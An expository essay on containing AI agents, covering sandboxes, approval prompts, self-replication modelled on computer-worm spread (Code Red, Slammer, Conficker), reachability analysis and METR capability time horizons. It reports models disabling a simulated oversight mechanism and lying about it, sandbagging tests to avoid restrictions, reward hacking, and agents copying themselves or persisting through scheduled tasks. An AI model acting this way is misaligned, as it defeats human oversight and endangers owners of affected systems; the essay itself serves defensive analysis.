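# From Prototype Agents to Wide Deployment: How Capability Trends Change the Problem of Containing AI

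## What it means to contain an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the model proposes the next action. Containment means keeping the agent within the systems and actions that people have allowed it, and being able to stop it if it leaves them. Researchers were writing about how to confine a hypothetical superintelligent machine years before any language model could operate a computer. People now use agents for work and give them passwords to real accounts.

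Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix an online shop's program, which sometimes charges customers twice. A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file. The harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, does this for it (many papers call the harness scaffolding). The harness passes the programmer's request and a list of tools to the model. The model responds with a command to search the code for the payment routine, and the harness runs the search and returns the matching lines. The model then writes a correction, and the harness saves it and runs the program's tests. Two tests fail, so the harness sends the error messages back to the model for another try. This continues until the tests pass or someone stops it.

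The job needs more access than it may seem to. The agent has to change files and run commands. It may also have to download a software library from the internet. To reproduce the bug, it may need a password for the payment database. The agent could do harm with any of this access if the model makes a mistake or follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

One common safeguard is to require the user's approval before an agent acts. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, by default asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Another safeguard is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from other systems so that a bad command damages only a copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes drawbacks of both. Users who approve requests repeatedly stop paying attention to what they approve, and a sandbox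 needs new configuration for each new capability. Users can also turn off the approval prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Some tradeoff between safety and usefulness is unavoidable, because an agent that can't reach a library or database from its sandbox may be unable to fix the bug it was assigned.

### Three containment tasks

Containment covers jobs that differ a good deal, and success at one may say little about the others.

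Before release, developers want to know what a model can do, including things they would never want it to do in public, such as breaking into a computer. So they test an agent on mock targets, and containment means keeping it inside the test environment. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the word in this sense, for barriers that let researchers test an unsafe system by preventing it from falsifying the tests, acquiring resources or hacking other machines. The testers control the hardware and can unplug the network cable, but the paper points out that this does not protect the monitoring software or the test results from a program on the same hardware.

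A deployed agent needs access to real systems to be useful, so containing it means keeping it within its permissions. For example, it may be allowed to edit the payment routine and read a test database, but not to issue refunds. How much this matters depends on where people deploy the agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists as factors the importance of the connected systems, the channels and resources the agent can reach, and the actions it has authority to take. Access to cloud computing gives an agent opportunities to create new computing resources. A customer service chatbot lacks those opportunities, even if it runs on the same model. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on adopting agents. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the main advice is to give agents no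 broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to start them on low-risk tasks.

An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of its model and harness on another machine. If that machine belongs to a stranger, no tester is watching the copy and no employer's permissions restrict it. Containment then resembles fighting a computer worm: defenders have to find copies and shut them down faster than new ones appear, on computers whose many owners may not know that anything is wrong. Building an excellent sandbox doesn't tell a laboratory how quickly a hosting company elsewhere would notice an intruder.

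### Speed, adaptation and autonomy

Speed is how fast an agent acts or spreads compared with the people and systems that would stop it. The same agent therefore counts as faster on a holiday weekend, when people respond more slowly. If the engineer on call needs twenty minutes to make sense of an alarm, they can't stop anything the agent finishes in that time. The usual remedy is to automate the response. Babcock and colleagues recommended tripwires, programs that watch a running system and shut it down when they detect an anomaly. They also foresaw that tripwires would fail in practice when developers, after enough apparent false alarms, ignored them or turned them off.

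Adaptation is an agent's ability to change its approach when an obstacle or a defence blocks it. The coding agent does this every time a test fails, and it needs to do so to be useful. Adaptation weakens fixed rules and patches, which close routes that a defender already knows about. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives a small illustration. Takashita planted eight holes in a trading application, each of which gave part of the program a path to something it should not reach. The existing safeguard, a list of forbidden strings of text, caught two of them, while a check that traced which parts of the program could reach which others caught all eight. Takashita also examined a coding agent's tools and ten kinds of effect they could have. With every tool named for an effect removed, the agent could still produce five of the ten, because it had a shell, a command line that can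 run almost anything on the computer.

The same person planted the holes and wrote the better check, so the score of eight to two doesn't generalize to other systems. But any list of forbidden routes covers only the routes somebody thought of, and an agent with a general-purpose tool can look for others.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or directing its steps. Greater autonomy makes it harder to rely on approving each step, partly because review takes time. If an agent takes 300 steps to fix a bug and each deserves half a minute's thought, reviewing them takes two and a half hours, which may be longer than fixing the bug by hand. A harmful plan can also consist of steps that look harmless. Reading a configuration file, opening a connection and copying a folder are all routine for a coding agent, but together they can amount to theft.

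Approval gets more complicated when agents can start other agents. Takashita treats this as a branching process. If each agent asks to start *b* new ones and the user approves a share *p* of the requests, each agent starts *p* × *b* others on average. When *p* is below 1/*b*, the chain dies out by itself. When *p* is above 1/*b*, the number of agents can keep growing even though the user refuses some requests, and only a cap on the total will reliably stop it. With four requests per agent, the threshold is one approval in four, and a user who approves prompts without reading them is well above it.

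An agent's autonomy depends on its harness as much as on its model. One company can supervise a model closely while another lets the same model act freely, so a single autonomy score for the model would describe neither deployment. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy by inspecting the orchestration code, the part of the harness that runs the agent, without running the agent.

### Capability, propensity and the off switch

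Capability is whether an agent can do something if it tries, and propensity is whether it tries. For example, a coding agent may be able to read every password on a machine but never do so. Bengio and colleagues argue that people could seriously lose control of an AI system only if it had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

Experiments often mix up capability and propensity. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues review, models had instructions to reach a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about it when confronted. This is decent evidence of capability, but much weaker evidence of what the same models would do after an ordinary request to fix a payment bug. Good behavior on ordinary requests doesn't show that an agent will stay contained, because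 a person can order it to break out or spread even if it has no propensity to do so on its own.

It has become harder to test what a model can do and how it will behave. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests after reading that high scores would bring restrictions. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior in real use, and a low score sometimes understates what a model can do.

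Whether anyone can switch off an agent that goes wrong depends on how the developer released its model. Users of a closed model send their requests to computers that the developer or a partner runs. If an agent built on such a model copies its harness to a stranger's machine, the copy still has to call those computers for every step, and the developer can cut off the account if someone notices. The developer can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own computer. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of release irreversible. Removing the file from a website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The host of a closed model can also roll out a fix to every user, while a fix for an open-weight model reaches only the users who install it.

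A developer can reliably shut off a closed model only while it controls the model's parameters. Anyone who stole them could keep running the model after the developer shut it off. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025.

### From closed boxes to daily use

Early work on containment assumed machines far more capable than today's agents, kept under much tighter restrictions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and found that even this would be considerably difficult to control. One worry was that a clever enough machine could persuade its keepers to release it. Babcock and colleagues (2017) brought the subject closer to ordinary computer security by sorting containment according to how much it burdens the people who use it. Heavy containment, such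 as releasing only a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, is the kind one might trust against a superintelligence. Medium containment adds modest burdens that a careful laboratory would accept. Light containment uses firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes, which are convenient enough for researchers who do not think they are building anything dangerous.

The sandbox around a coding agent is light containment by that scale. Babcock and colleagues doubted that light containment was enough on its own, because people had found critical flaws within the previous two years in every major sandboxing or virtualization product they looked at. They proposed stacking several dissimilar barriers so that a single flaw would not defeat them all. They regarded containment as a way to test AI systems while researchers worked on making them trustworthy, rather than as a long-term solution.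 They also worried that researchers would break something vital in a container that got in the way of their work, which is roughly what a user does by turning off all the approval prompts.

Tests of real language-model agents followed in 2023. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to assess whether the model could replicate and acquire resources on its own. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this, though OpenAI described the experiments as preliminary. ARC had not trained the model further for the task and had not yet tested the final version.

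ARC's evaluation team, then called ARC Evals and later METR, published a fuller study the same year. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents and tested them on twelve tasks. The tasks covered skills needed for what they called autonomous replication and adaptation: acquiring resources, making copies, and coping with new challenges "in the wild". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists two of the tasks closest to copying: writing a new language-model agent, and writing a script that restarts an agent whenever its machine restarts. A human overseer reviewed risky steps. The agents managed only the easiest tasks. The researchers, who described the work as a pilot study, were testing ability rather than inclination, and they warned that the failures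 put no upper bound on the risk. Agents were also weak at more mundane jobs. The best GPT-4 agent had a success rate of 10.59% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic working websites, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023).

Three years later, agents are in daily use and can complete tasks many times longer than before. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, describes deployments from email triage to cyber espionage and finds that Claude Code is working on its own for longer. CISA describes agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the growing deployment and capabilities of autonomous agents among the past year's key developments. During that year there were also incidents in which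 agents acted outside their tests.

The agents of 2023 were prototypes that researchers set up to show a capability under test conditions, and nobody relied on them for work. If a prototype copies itself in a laboratory, we learn that this is possible with that model, harness, machines and instructions, but not how often agents in ordinary use have the opportunity to do the same, how often one tries without being told to, or how long a copy lasts before somebody finds it. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs will probably never appear in a laboratory, but it should appear about ten times in a million runs. Wide use also gives defenders more failures to learn from and agents of their own to use. If an escape or a copy is possible, what else must we know to predict whether containment will hold at scale?

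## Mathematical models of spread and removal, and the record of earlier computer worms

A population of self-copying agents grows when the agents copy themselves faster than defenders remove the copies. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections. Since at least 1991, computer scientists have applied it to malicious programs that spread from machine to machine. A program that does this without anyone's help is called a worm.

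### Copying against removal

Suppose each running copy of an agent would make *c* successful copies an hour if every machine it tried were suitable, meaning that the agent could get in and run there. If only a share *s* of those machines is suitable, each copy makes *c* × *s* new copies an hour. Meanwhile defenders find copies and shut them down at a removal rate *m*, the share of running copies they remove per hour. If a copy lasts ten days (240 hours) on average, *m* is 1/240, or about 0.0042. With *N* copies running, the population changes each hour by

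(*c* × *s* − *m*) × *N*

The number of copies grows if *c* × *s* is larger than *m*, or equivalently if *s* is above *m*/*c*. It shrinks if *c* × *s* is smaller than *m*. The starting number of copies does not affect this condition.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the same condition for agents that rent their computers instead of breaking into them. They describe four levels of independence. A level 1 agent runs on a sponsor's money and accounts, and the sponsor can turn it off. At level 2 it earns at least as much as it spends, but it still stops if its host shuts it down. At level 3 it rents new machines to run copies of itself, and it persists if it creates copies faster than others remove them. At level 4 it also rewrites its own strategies and code when platforms act against it.

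Here the spawning rate is *c* × *s*, and the takedown rate is *m*. A suitable machine is one whose owner will accept the agent's payment, and copies that run out of money add to *m*. Qu and colleagues think the technical components for this exist, but they see limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long. In one 2025 test they cite, agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard.

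For a worked example, suppose an agent tries one machine an hour and succeeds on one suitable machine in three, so *c* is about 0.33. With removal after ten days, the threshold for *s* is 0.0042/0.33, or about 1.3%. The population grows if more than about one in 80 of the machines it tries is suitable. Faster removal raises the threshold:

| Average time before removal | *m*, per hour | Suitable share needed for growth |
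|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.0042 | about 1.3% |
| 1 day | 0.042 | about 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.33 | 100% |
| 1 hour | 1 | growth impossible |

A copy that lasts an hour makes an average of one-third of a new copy, even if every machine is suitable, so the population dies out.

Whether a copy lasts one day or ten can determine whether the population shrinks or grows. Suppose one machine in ten is suitable. A copy that lasts ten days tries 240 machines, finds 24 suitable ones and makes eight copies, so the population doubles about once a day. A copy that lasts one day makes 0.8 copies on average, so the population halves about every three and a half days.

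These are averages, and a small population can do better or worse by chance. If defenders are equally likely to find a copy at any moment, even a copy that makes eight others on average has a one-in-eight chance that its line dies out. Chance matters more near the threshold. Takashita simulated agents that start other agents and counted a run as an escape if it reached 100,000 agents. With an average of 1.1 new agents each, between 21% and 33% of runs escaped, depending on how many requests each agent made. With an average of two, 90% escaped when nothing capped the total number of agents. With an average of three, nearly all escaped, typically within 11 generations.

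Every input in the worked example is a guess. Laboratory experiments have since measured copying times and success rates, and there are records of how long intruders go unnoticed, but *s* is harder to estimate. An agent that carries its own open-weight model needs a machine with a security hole it can use and enough memory to run the model. If 20% of machines have such a hole and 5% of those have enough memory, *s* is 1%, and the population shrinks under ten-day removal. If 10% of those have enough memory, *s* is 2% and the population grows. I don't think anyone should trust a forecast that depends on that difference.

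### Four worms

Code Red spread in July 2001 among web servers with a flaw that Microsoft had patched about three weeks earlier. Its first version did little damage because every copy generated the same list of random addresses, so new copies mostly tried machines that were already infected or immune. On July 19 a nearly identical version appeared in which each copy generated its own list. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and claffy, *Code-Red*, 2002). In the model's terms, the new version tried machines at the same rate but had a much larger *s*.

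Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a growth curve to the Code Red outbreak. Their model leaves out removal, since few owners did anything on the first day, but it allows for the worm running out of targets. When a share *a* of the vulnerable machines is infected, each copy infects *K* × (1 − *a*) more per hour, where *K* is the starting value of *c* × *s*, about 1.8 in this outbreak. The curve rises exponentially, then flattens as *a* approaches 1.

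Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight that day; defenders did not stop it. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, concluded that it would otherwise have infected more machines, although growth was already slowing. The worm survived on machines with wrong clocks and returned on August 1.

The worm's return was a natural test of the model, because the code was the same and only the number of vulnerable servers had changed. *K* was now about 0.7, from which Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level. Direct measurements show a smaller drop. Moore, Shannon and claffy probed 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day and found only 32% patched before the worm came back. The second outbreak also reached about 275,000 addresses in a day, roughly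 three quarters as many as the first. Some internet providers had blocked web traffic to slow the worm, which may explain part of the gap. The model was right that fewer servers were vulnerable, but it would have given a poor estimate of how many had been patched.

Slammer, in January 2003, was far faster. It attacked Microsoft database software, although a patch had been available for about six months. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes this speed to the worm's small size. The whole worm fitted in a single 404-byte packet, and each copy could send packets as fast as its connection allowed without waiting for replies. Each copy initially infected about seven machines a minute.

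The usual figure for Slammer's doubling time is 8.5 seconds, against 37 minutes for Code Red. The 8.5 seconds seems to be the time one copy took to make one more. If each copy made seven more a minute and growth was continuous, the population would double in about six seconds. With either doubling time for Slammer, people had no chance to intervene. Many sites were filtering its traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that this did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Slammer slowed because it clogged the networks it was using and ran out of targets.

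An agent that carries its own model can't spread like this, because it has to move gigabytes of parameters and start the model before the new copy can do anything. Conficker, which lasted for years, is a more useful comparison in that respect.

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* cites several reports that it infected 7 to 15 million machines. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web domains a day, and the worm's author needed to register only one of them to send instructions. Companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block all the domains before the author could use them. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domains a day, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US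 Department of Homeland Security. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries, and it largely succeeded.

The Conficker Working Group did not succeed in cleaning the infected machines, which its members considered their biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years, long after the attackers had abandoned them. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by an estimated 37% a year, and national programs to help people clean their computers had no visible effect on that rate.

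That equals a removal rate of about 0.00005 an hour. At that rate, the agent in the worked example could keep growing even if only about one machine in 6,000 were suitable. The rate is probably too low for agents. Conficker's leftover copies did little that an owner would notice, and some internet providers may have judged them too harmless to act on. A large model running on someone's hardware uses a lot of computing power, which gives the owner more reason to investigate.

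Blocking the domains worked because the infected machines needed instructions from outside. An agent that calls a closed model has a similar weakness, but if it carries an open-weight model, defenders have to clean up each machine individually, which went very badly with Conficker.

WannaCry, in May 2017, encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of Windows computers and demanded payment to unlock them. Each copy first tried to contact a particular web domain and shut itself down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the domain until the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed it in the code and registered it, which stopped most of the spread. As with Code Red, the outbreak ended because of something the author had put in the program, and defenders can't count on future worms having such a feature.

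Microsoft had released a patch before each of these four worms began to spread, so the machines each worm could infect were those whose owners hadn't installed the patch.

### How soon containment has to begin

A worm's speed determines how long defenders have to respond. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among 4.3 billion internet addresses and each infected machine trying ten addresses a second. They ran each case at least 100 times and judged defences by the 95th percentile of infections, because a worm that happens to find vulnerable machines early can spread much further than average. After four hours with no defence, the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average and 80% at the 95th percentile.

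They compared two defences. With blacklisting, once the system identifies an infected machine, every other machine ignores it. They counted the worm as contained if it reached no more than 1% of vulnerable machines in a day, and blacklisting achieved this only if the system reacted to each infection within 20 minutes. This limit follows from the growth condition, because an infected machine making ten tries a second takes about 20 minutes to find a vulnerable one. A faster reaction cuts it off before it has infected another machine.

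With content filtering, the system works out a signature of the worm from the first infection and then blocks everything that matches, whichever machine sent it. That allowed a reaction time of two hours. Faster worms left much less time:

| Tries per second | Defence | Outcome | Reaction time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Blacklisting | At most 1% infected | 20 minutes |
| 10 | Content filtering | At most 1% infected | 2 hours |
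| 100 | Blacklisting | At most 10% infected | 3 minutes |
| 100 | Content filtering | At most 10% infected | 18 minutes |

At 1,000 tries a second, even content filtering had to begin within about two minutes.

All of these figures apply only if the whole internet takes part. When Moore, Shannon and colleagues put filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks, the Code Red-like worm still infected over 25% of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. But against a worm ten times faster, filters at the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18% however quickly they reacted, because the worm still spread through the 0.3% of paths between networks that those providers didn't cover.

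The agent in the worked example is much slower. If one machine in ten is suitable, a copy needs 30 hours to make another, so defenders who reliably removed every copy within 30 hours would contain it. Human staff could do this if they noticed the copies, but slow spread can make copies harder to notice. Staniford and colleagues argued that a worm hidden in normal traffic could take over more than ten million machines without the burst of activity that revealed Code Red. The simple model treats *c* and *m* as independent, but an agent that tries fewer machines may also last longer on each one.

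Defenders also need to know how many copies there are, and these were hard to count even for Code Red. In the first half of August 2001, Moore, Shannon and claffy saw two million addresses sending out the worm, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Many machines had changed address and been counted again.

### When the agent changes its method

In the model, *s* is the proportion of the machines an agent tries that are suitable, which can be much higher than the proportion of all machines that are suitable. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, sent seven of every eight tries to addresses close to its own, where similar machines tend to cluster. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, observed that Conficker searched near machines it had already infected. Staniford and colleagues calculated that a worm released with a complete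 list of vulnerable machines could infect them all in tens of seconds. An agent that researches its targets first would also raise *s*, but the research takes time and so lowers *c*.

Patches lower *s*, and for an ordinary worm they lower it permanently. Nimda, a worm from September 2001, was a partial exception because it had at least five ways to spread, including email and back doors left by other worms, and closing one left the others open. Nimda had only the methods its author had given it, and Conficker gained new ones only when its author released a new version, but an agent might find new methods on its own.

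Suppose a patch cuts the suitable share in the worked example from 10% to 1%, with removal still taking ten days. Copies are now removed only slightly faster than they replicate, so the population takes about five weeks to halve. If 1,000 copies were running when the patch came out, about 500 are still running five weeks later, and each can look for another way in. If one succeeds and shares the method, *s* goes back up and growth resumes. Defenders can patch first and clean up slowly when a worm cannot change its methods, but slow cleanup gives an adaptive agent time to find a way around the patch.

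Adaptation also weakens content filtering. Moore, Shannon and colleagues noted that if a worm changes form so often that every infected machine needs its own signature, filtering works no better than blacklisting. For the Code Red-like worm, that would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes. A filter that recognized an agent's behavior instead of its code might do better, but the simulations didn't include one.

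### When the agent doesn't need to copy itself

Growth doesn't matter if an operator has already started thousands of agents on machines it pays for, because they don't have to break into anything to reach a large scale. Reachability matters instead, meaning which files, accounts and other agents each one can get to, directly or through a chain of connections.

Connections that change over time make this hard to check. Takashita gives an example with four machines, A, B, C and D. The defender wants to keep A and B apart from C and D. At even-numbered steps, A is connected to B and C to D. At odd-numbered steps, A is connected to C and B to D. A defender who looks only at an even step sees no connection between the two sides and blocks nothing. But an intruder on A can move to B at that step and to D at the next. To keep the sides apart without knowing the timetable, the defender has to block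 both A–C and B–D permanently.

Takashita then built a network of 16,384 machines on the same principle. No connection between its two halves was visible at 93% of steps, yet a defender without the timetable had to block 8,192 connections to separate them. An intruder could reach 99% of the machines in 14 steps. A defender who watched for half of the 14-step cycle and blocked every connection seen between the halves succeeded only about half the time. One who knew the timetable had to block only 585 connections at once, on average, but failed every time if their clock was one step off.

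Takashita designed that artificial network to rotate, which most networks don't do. In records of the internet from 2024 to 2026, the connections that crossed a boundary at any time in two years numbered only 1.5 to 1.6 times as many as in a typical monthly snapshot. A defender relying on one such snapshot would have caught more than 60% of those connections, whereas a snapshot of the artificial network usually contained none of its boundary-crossing connections.

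It isn't clear which case a large deployment of agents resembles more. Agents can load tools when they need them, receive temporary passwords and leave work for other agents to pick up. Takashita examined a coding agent with 143 tools, of which only 43 were visible at the start of the session. Those 43 could already produce all ten kinds of effect, so in this case a snapshot taken at the start would miss 100 tools but no kind of effect.

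Six of the ten kinds of effect could outlast a reset of the agent's memory. These included saving code to a shared repository, scheduling a future task and starting another agent. Removing every tool that reached the network blocked none of the six. The counts come from a single session in which the agent classified its own tools, so they may not hold elsewhere. But anyone who disconnects a misbehaving agent should also cancel the tasks it scheduled and check the code it saved before another agent runs it.

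## How growth in agent capability is measured

A more capable agent can exploit security holes that a weaker one can't, and it wastes fewer attempts. In the growth condition for self-copying agents, that raises both *s*, the suitable share of machines, and *c*, the copying rate. Predicting whether a defence will still work next year therefore requires an estimate of how fast agents are improving. Ordinary benchmark scores are poor measures of this, because a percentage means little outside its own test and stops rising once models get nearly everything right. METR instead uses the time horizon, which measures an agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert.

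### From a set of tasks to one number

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score. Its suite had 228 of them as of January 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are trivial, such as looking up a fact. One of the longer ones, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one expert succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts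 as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that a task typically got about four human attempts, and that for 29% of tasks METR had no valid timing and used a value supplied by an expert instead.

Next, METR puts a model in a harness and adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Reviewers check for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and rescore any runs in which they find it.

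METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task of length *t*, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when *p* is 50%. *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles, and for the same *β*, a more capable agent has a higher *α*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is 50%, so its base-2 logarithm is *α*/*β*. At 80% success the log-odds are about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is the 50% time horizon halved 1.39/*β* times.

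Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours and *β* is 0.6. The curve then predicts:

| Time a human expert needs | Agent's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% time horizon is about 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. An employer who wants reliable work cares about the tasks an agent usually completes, but the longer tasks it usually fails may matter more for containment, because an agent that can keep trying may need to succeed only once. If each attempt at a 16-hour task had an independent 23% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 93% chance of at least one success.

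In practice, retries help less than that, because much of the variation in success is between tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it first estimated at a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying with the same setup is clearly useful only for the tasks with mixed results.

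### Difficulty, not running time

A 12-hour time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can run unattended. METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent five times faster than a person would finish a 12-hour task in under two and a half hours, so a defender who mistook the time horizon for the agent's running time would expect to have far more time than they do.

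An agent with a short time horizon can run for weeks if its work comes in small pieces. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is one in which each step depends on earlier steps, such as debugging a system where every fix exposes another fault.

The human completion times come from people who have never seen the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their own job. For office work, this makes agents look better than they are. The comparison is fairer for an agent that has just gained access to a stranger's computer, because a human intruder wouldn't know the machine either.

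A model's measured time horizon also depends on the harness it runs in. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. The estimated time horizon for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the margins of error for the time horizons, but a direct comparison of task scores showed that o3 and GPT-4o did do better under Vivaria. Somebody with a better harness may therefore get more out of the same model.

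### The trend and the numbers behind it

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their coauthors (2025) estimated a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released a second version of the measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

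| Models released since | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth looks faster in recent years with either version of the tasks. But the drop from 165 days to 131 comes mostly from changing the tasks. The new estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than the old ones, while the estimate for GPT-5 was 55% higher, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 2019 figure hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

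These are the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates for some well-known models. The first five date from January 2026 and the last from March:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
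| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026) and affected earlier models less. METR had first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. GPT-5's corrected value could be as low as 2.9 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.5 at about five hours. The correction does not much change the measured growth in capability, because Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and its estimated time horizon was more than twice as long.

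Nguyen and Fithian point out that doubling an agent's time horizon isn't equally hard everywhere on the scale. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the agents, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes is only slightly harder for an agent than one that takes three. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

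The best models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the rapid growth measured since 2023 may come from this crossing, since a small improvement there produces a large jump in the time horizon. The crossing can't explain the growth in the time horizon from one hour to 12 hours, because difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time over that range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential pattern.

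The human timings are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much they matter. METR treats each task's length as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or a guess. Accounting for that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timings were systematically wrong by as much as experts typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

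The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every time horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises one possible error of this kind, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger experts, and the public data can't rule it out.

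### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them; the other 26 lengths were estimates. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies at or beyond the longest task lengths in the data, and small changes in the analysis can change the estimate greatly. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the confidence interval is more than 12 times the lower end.

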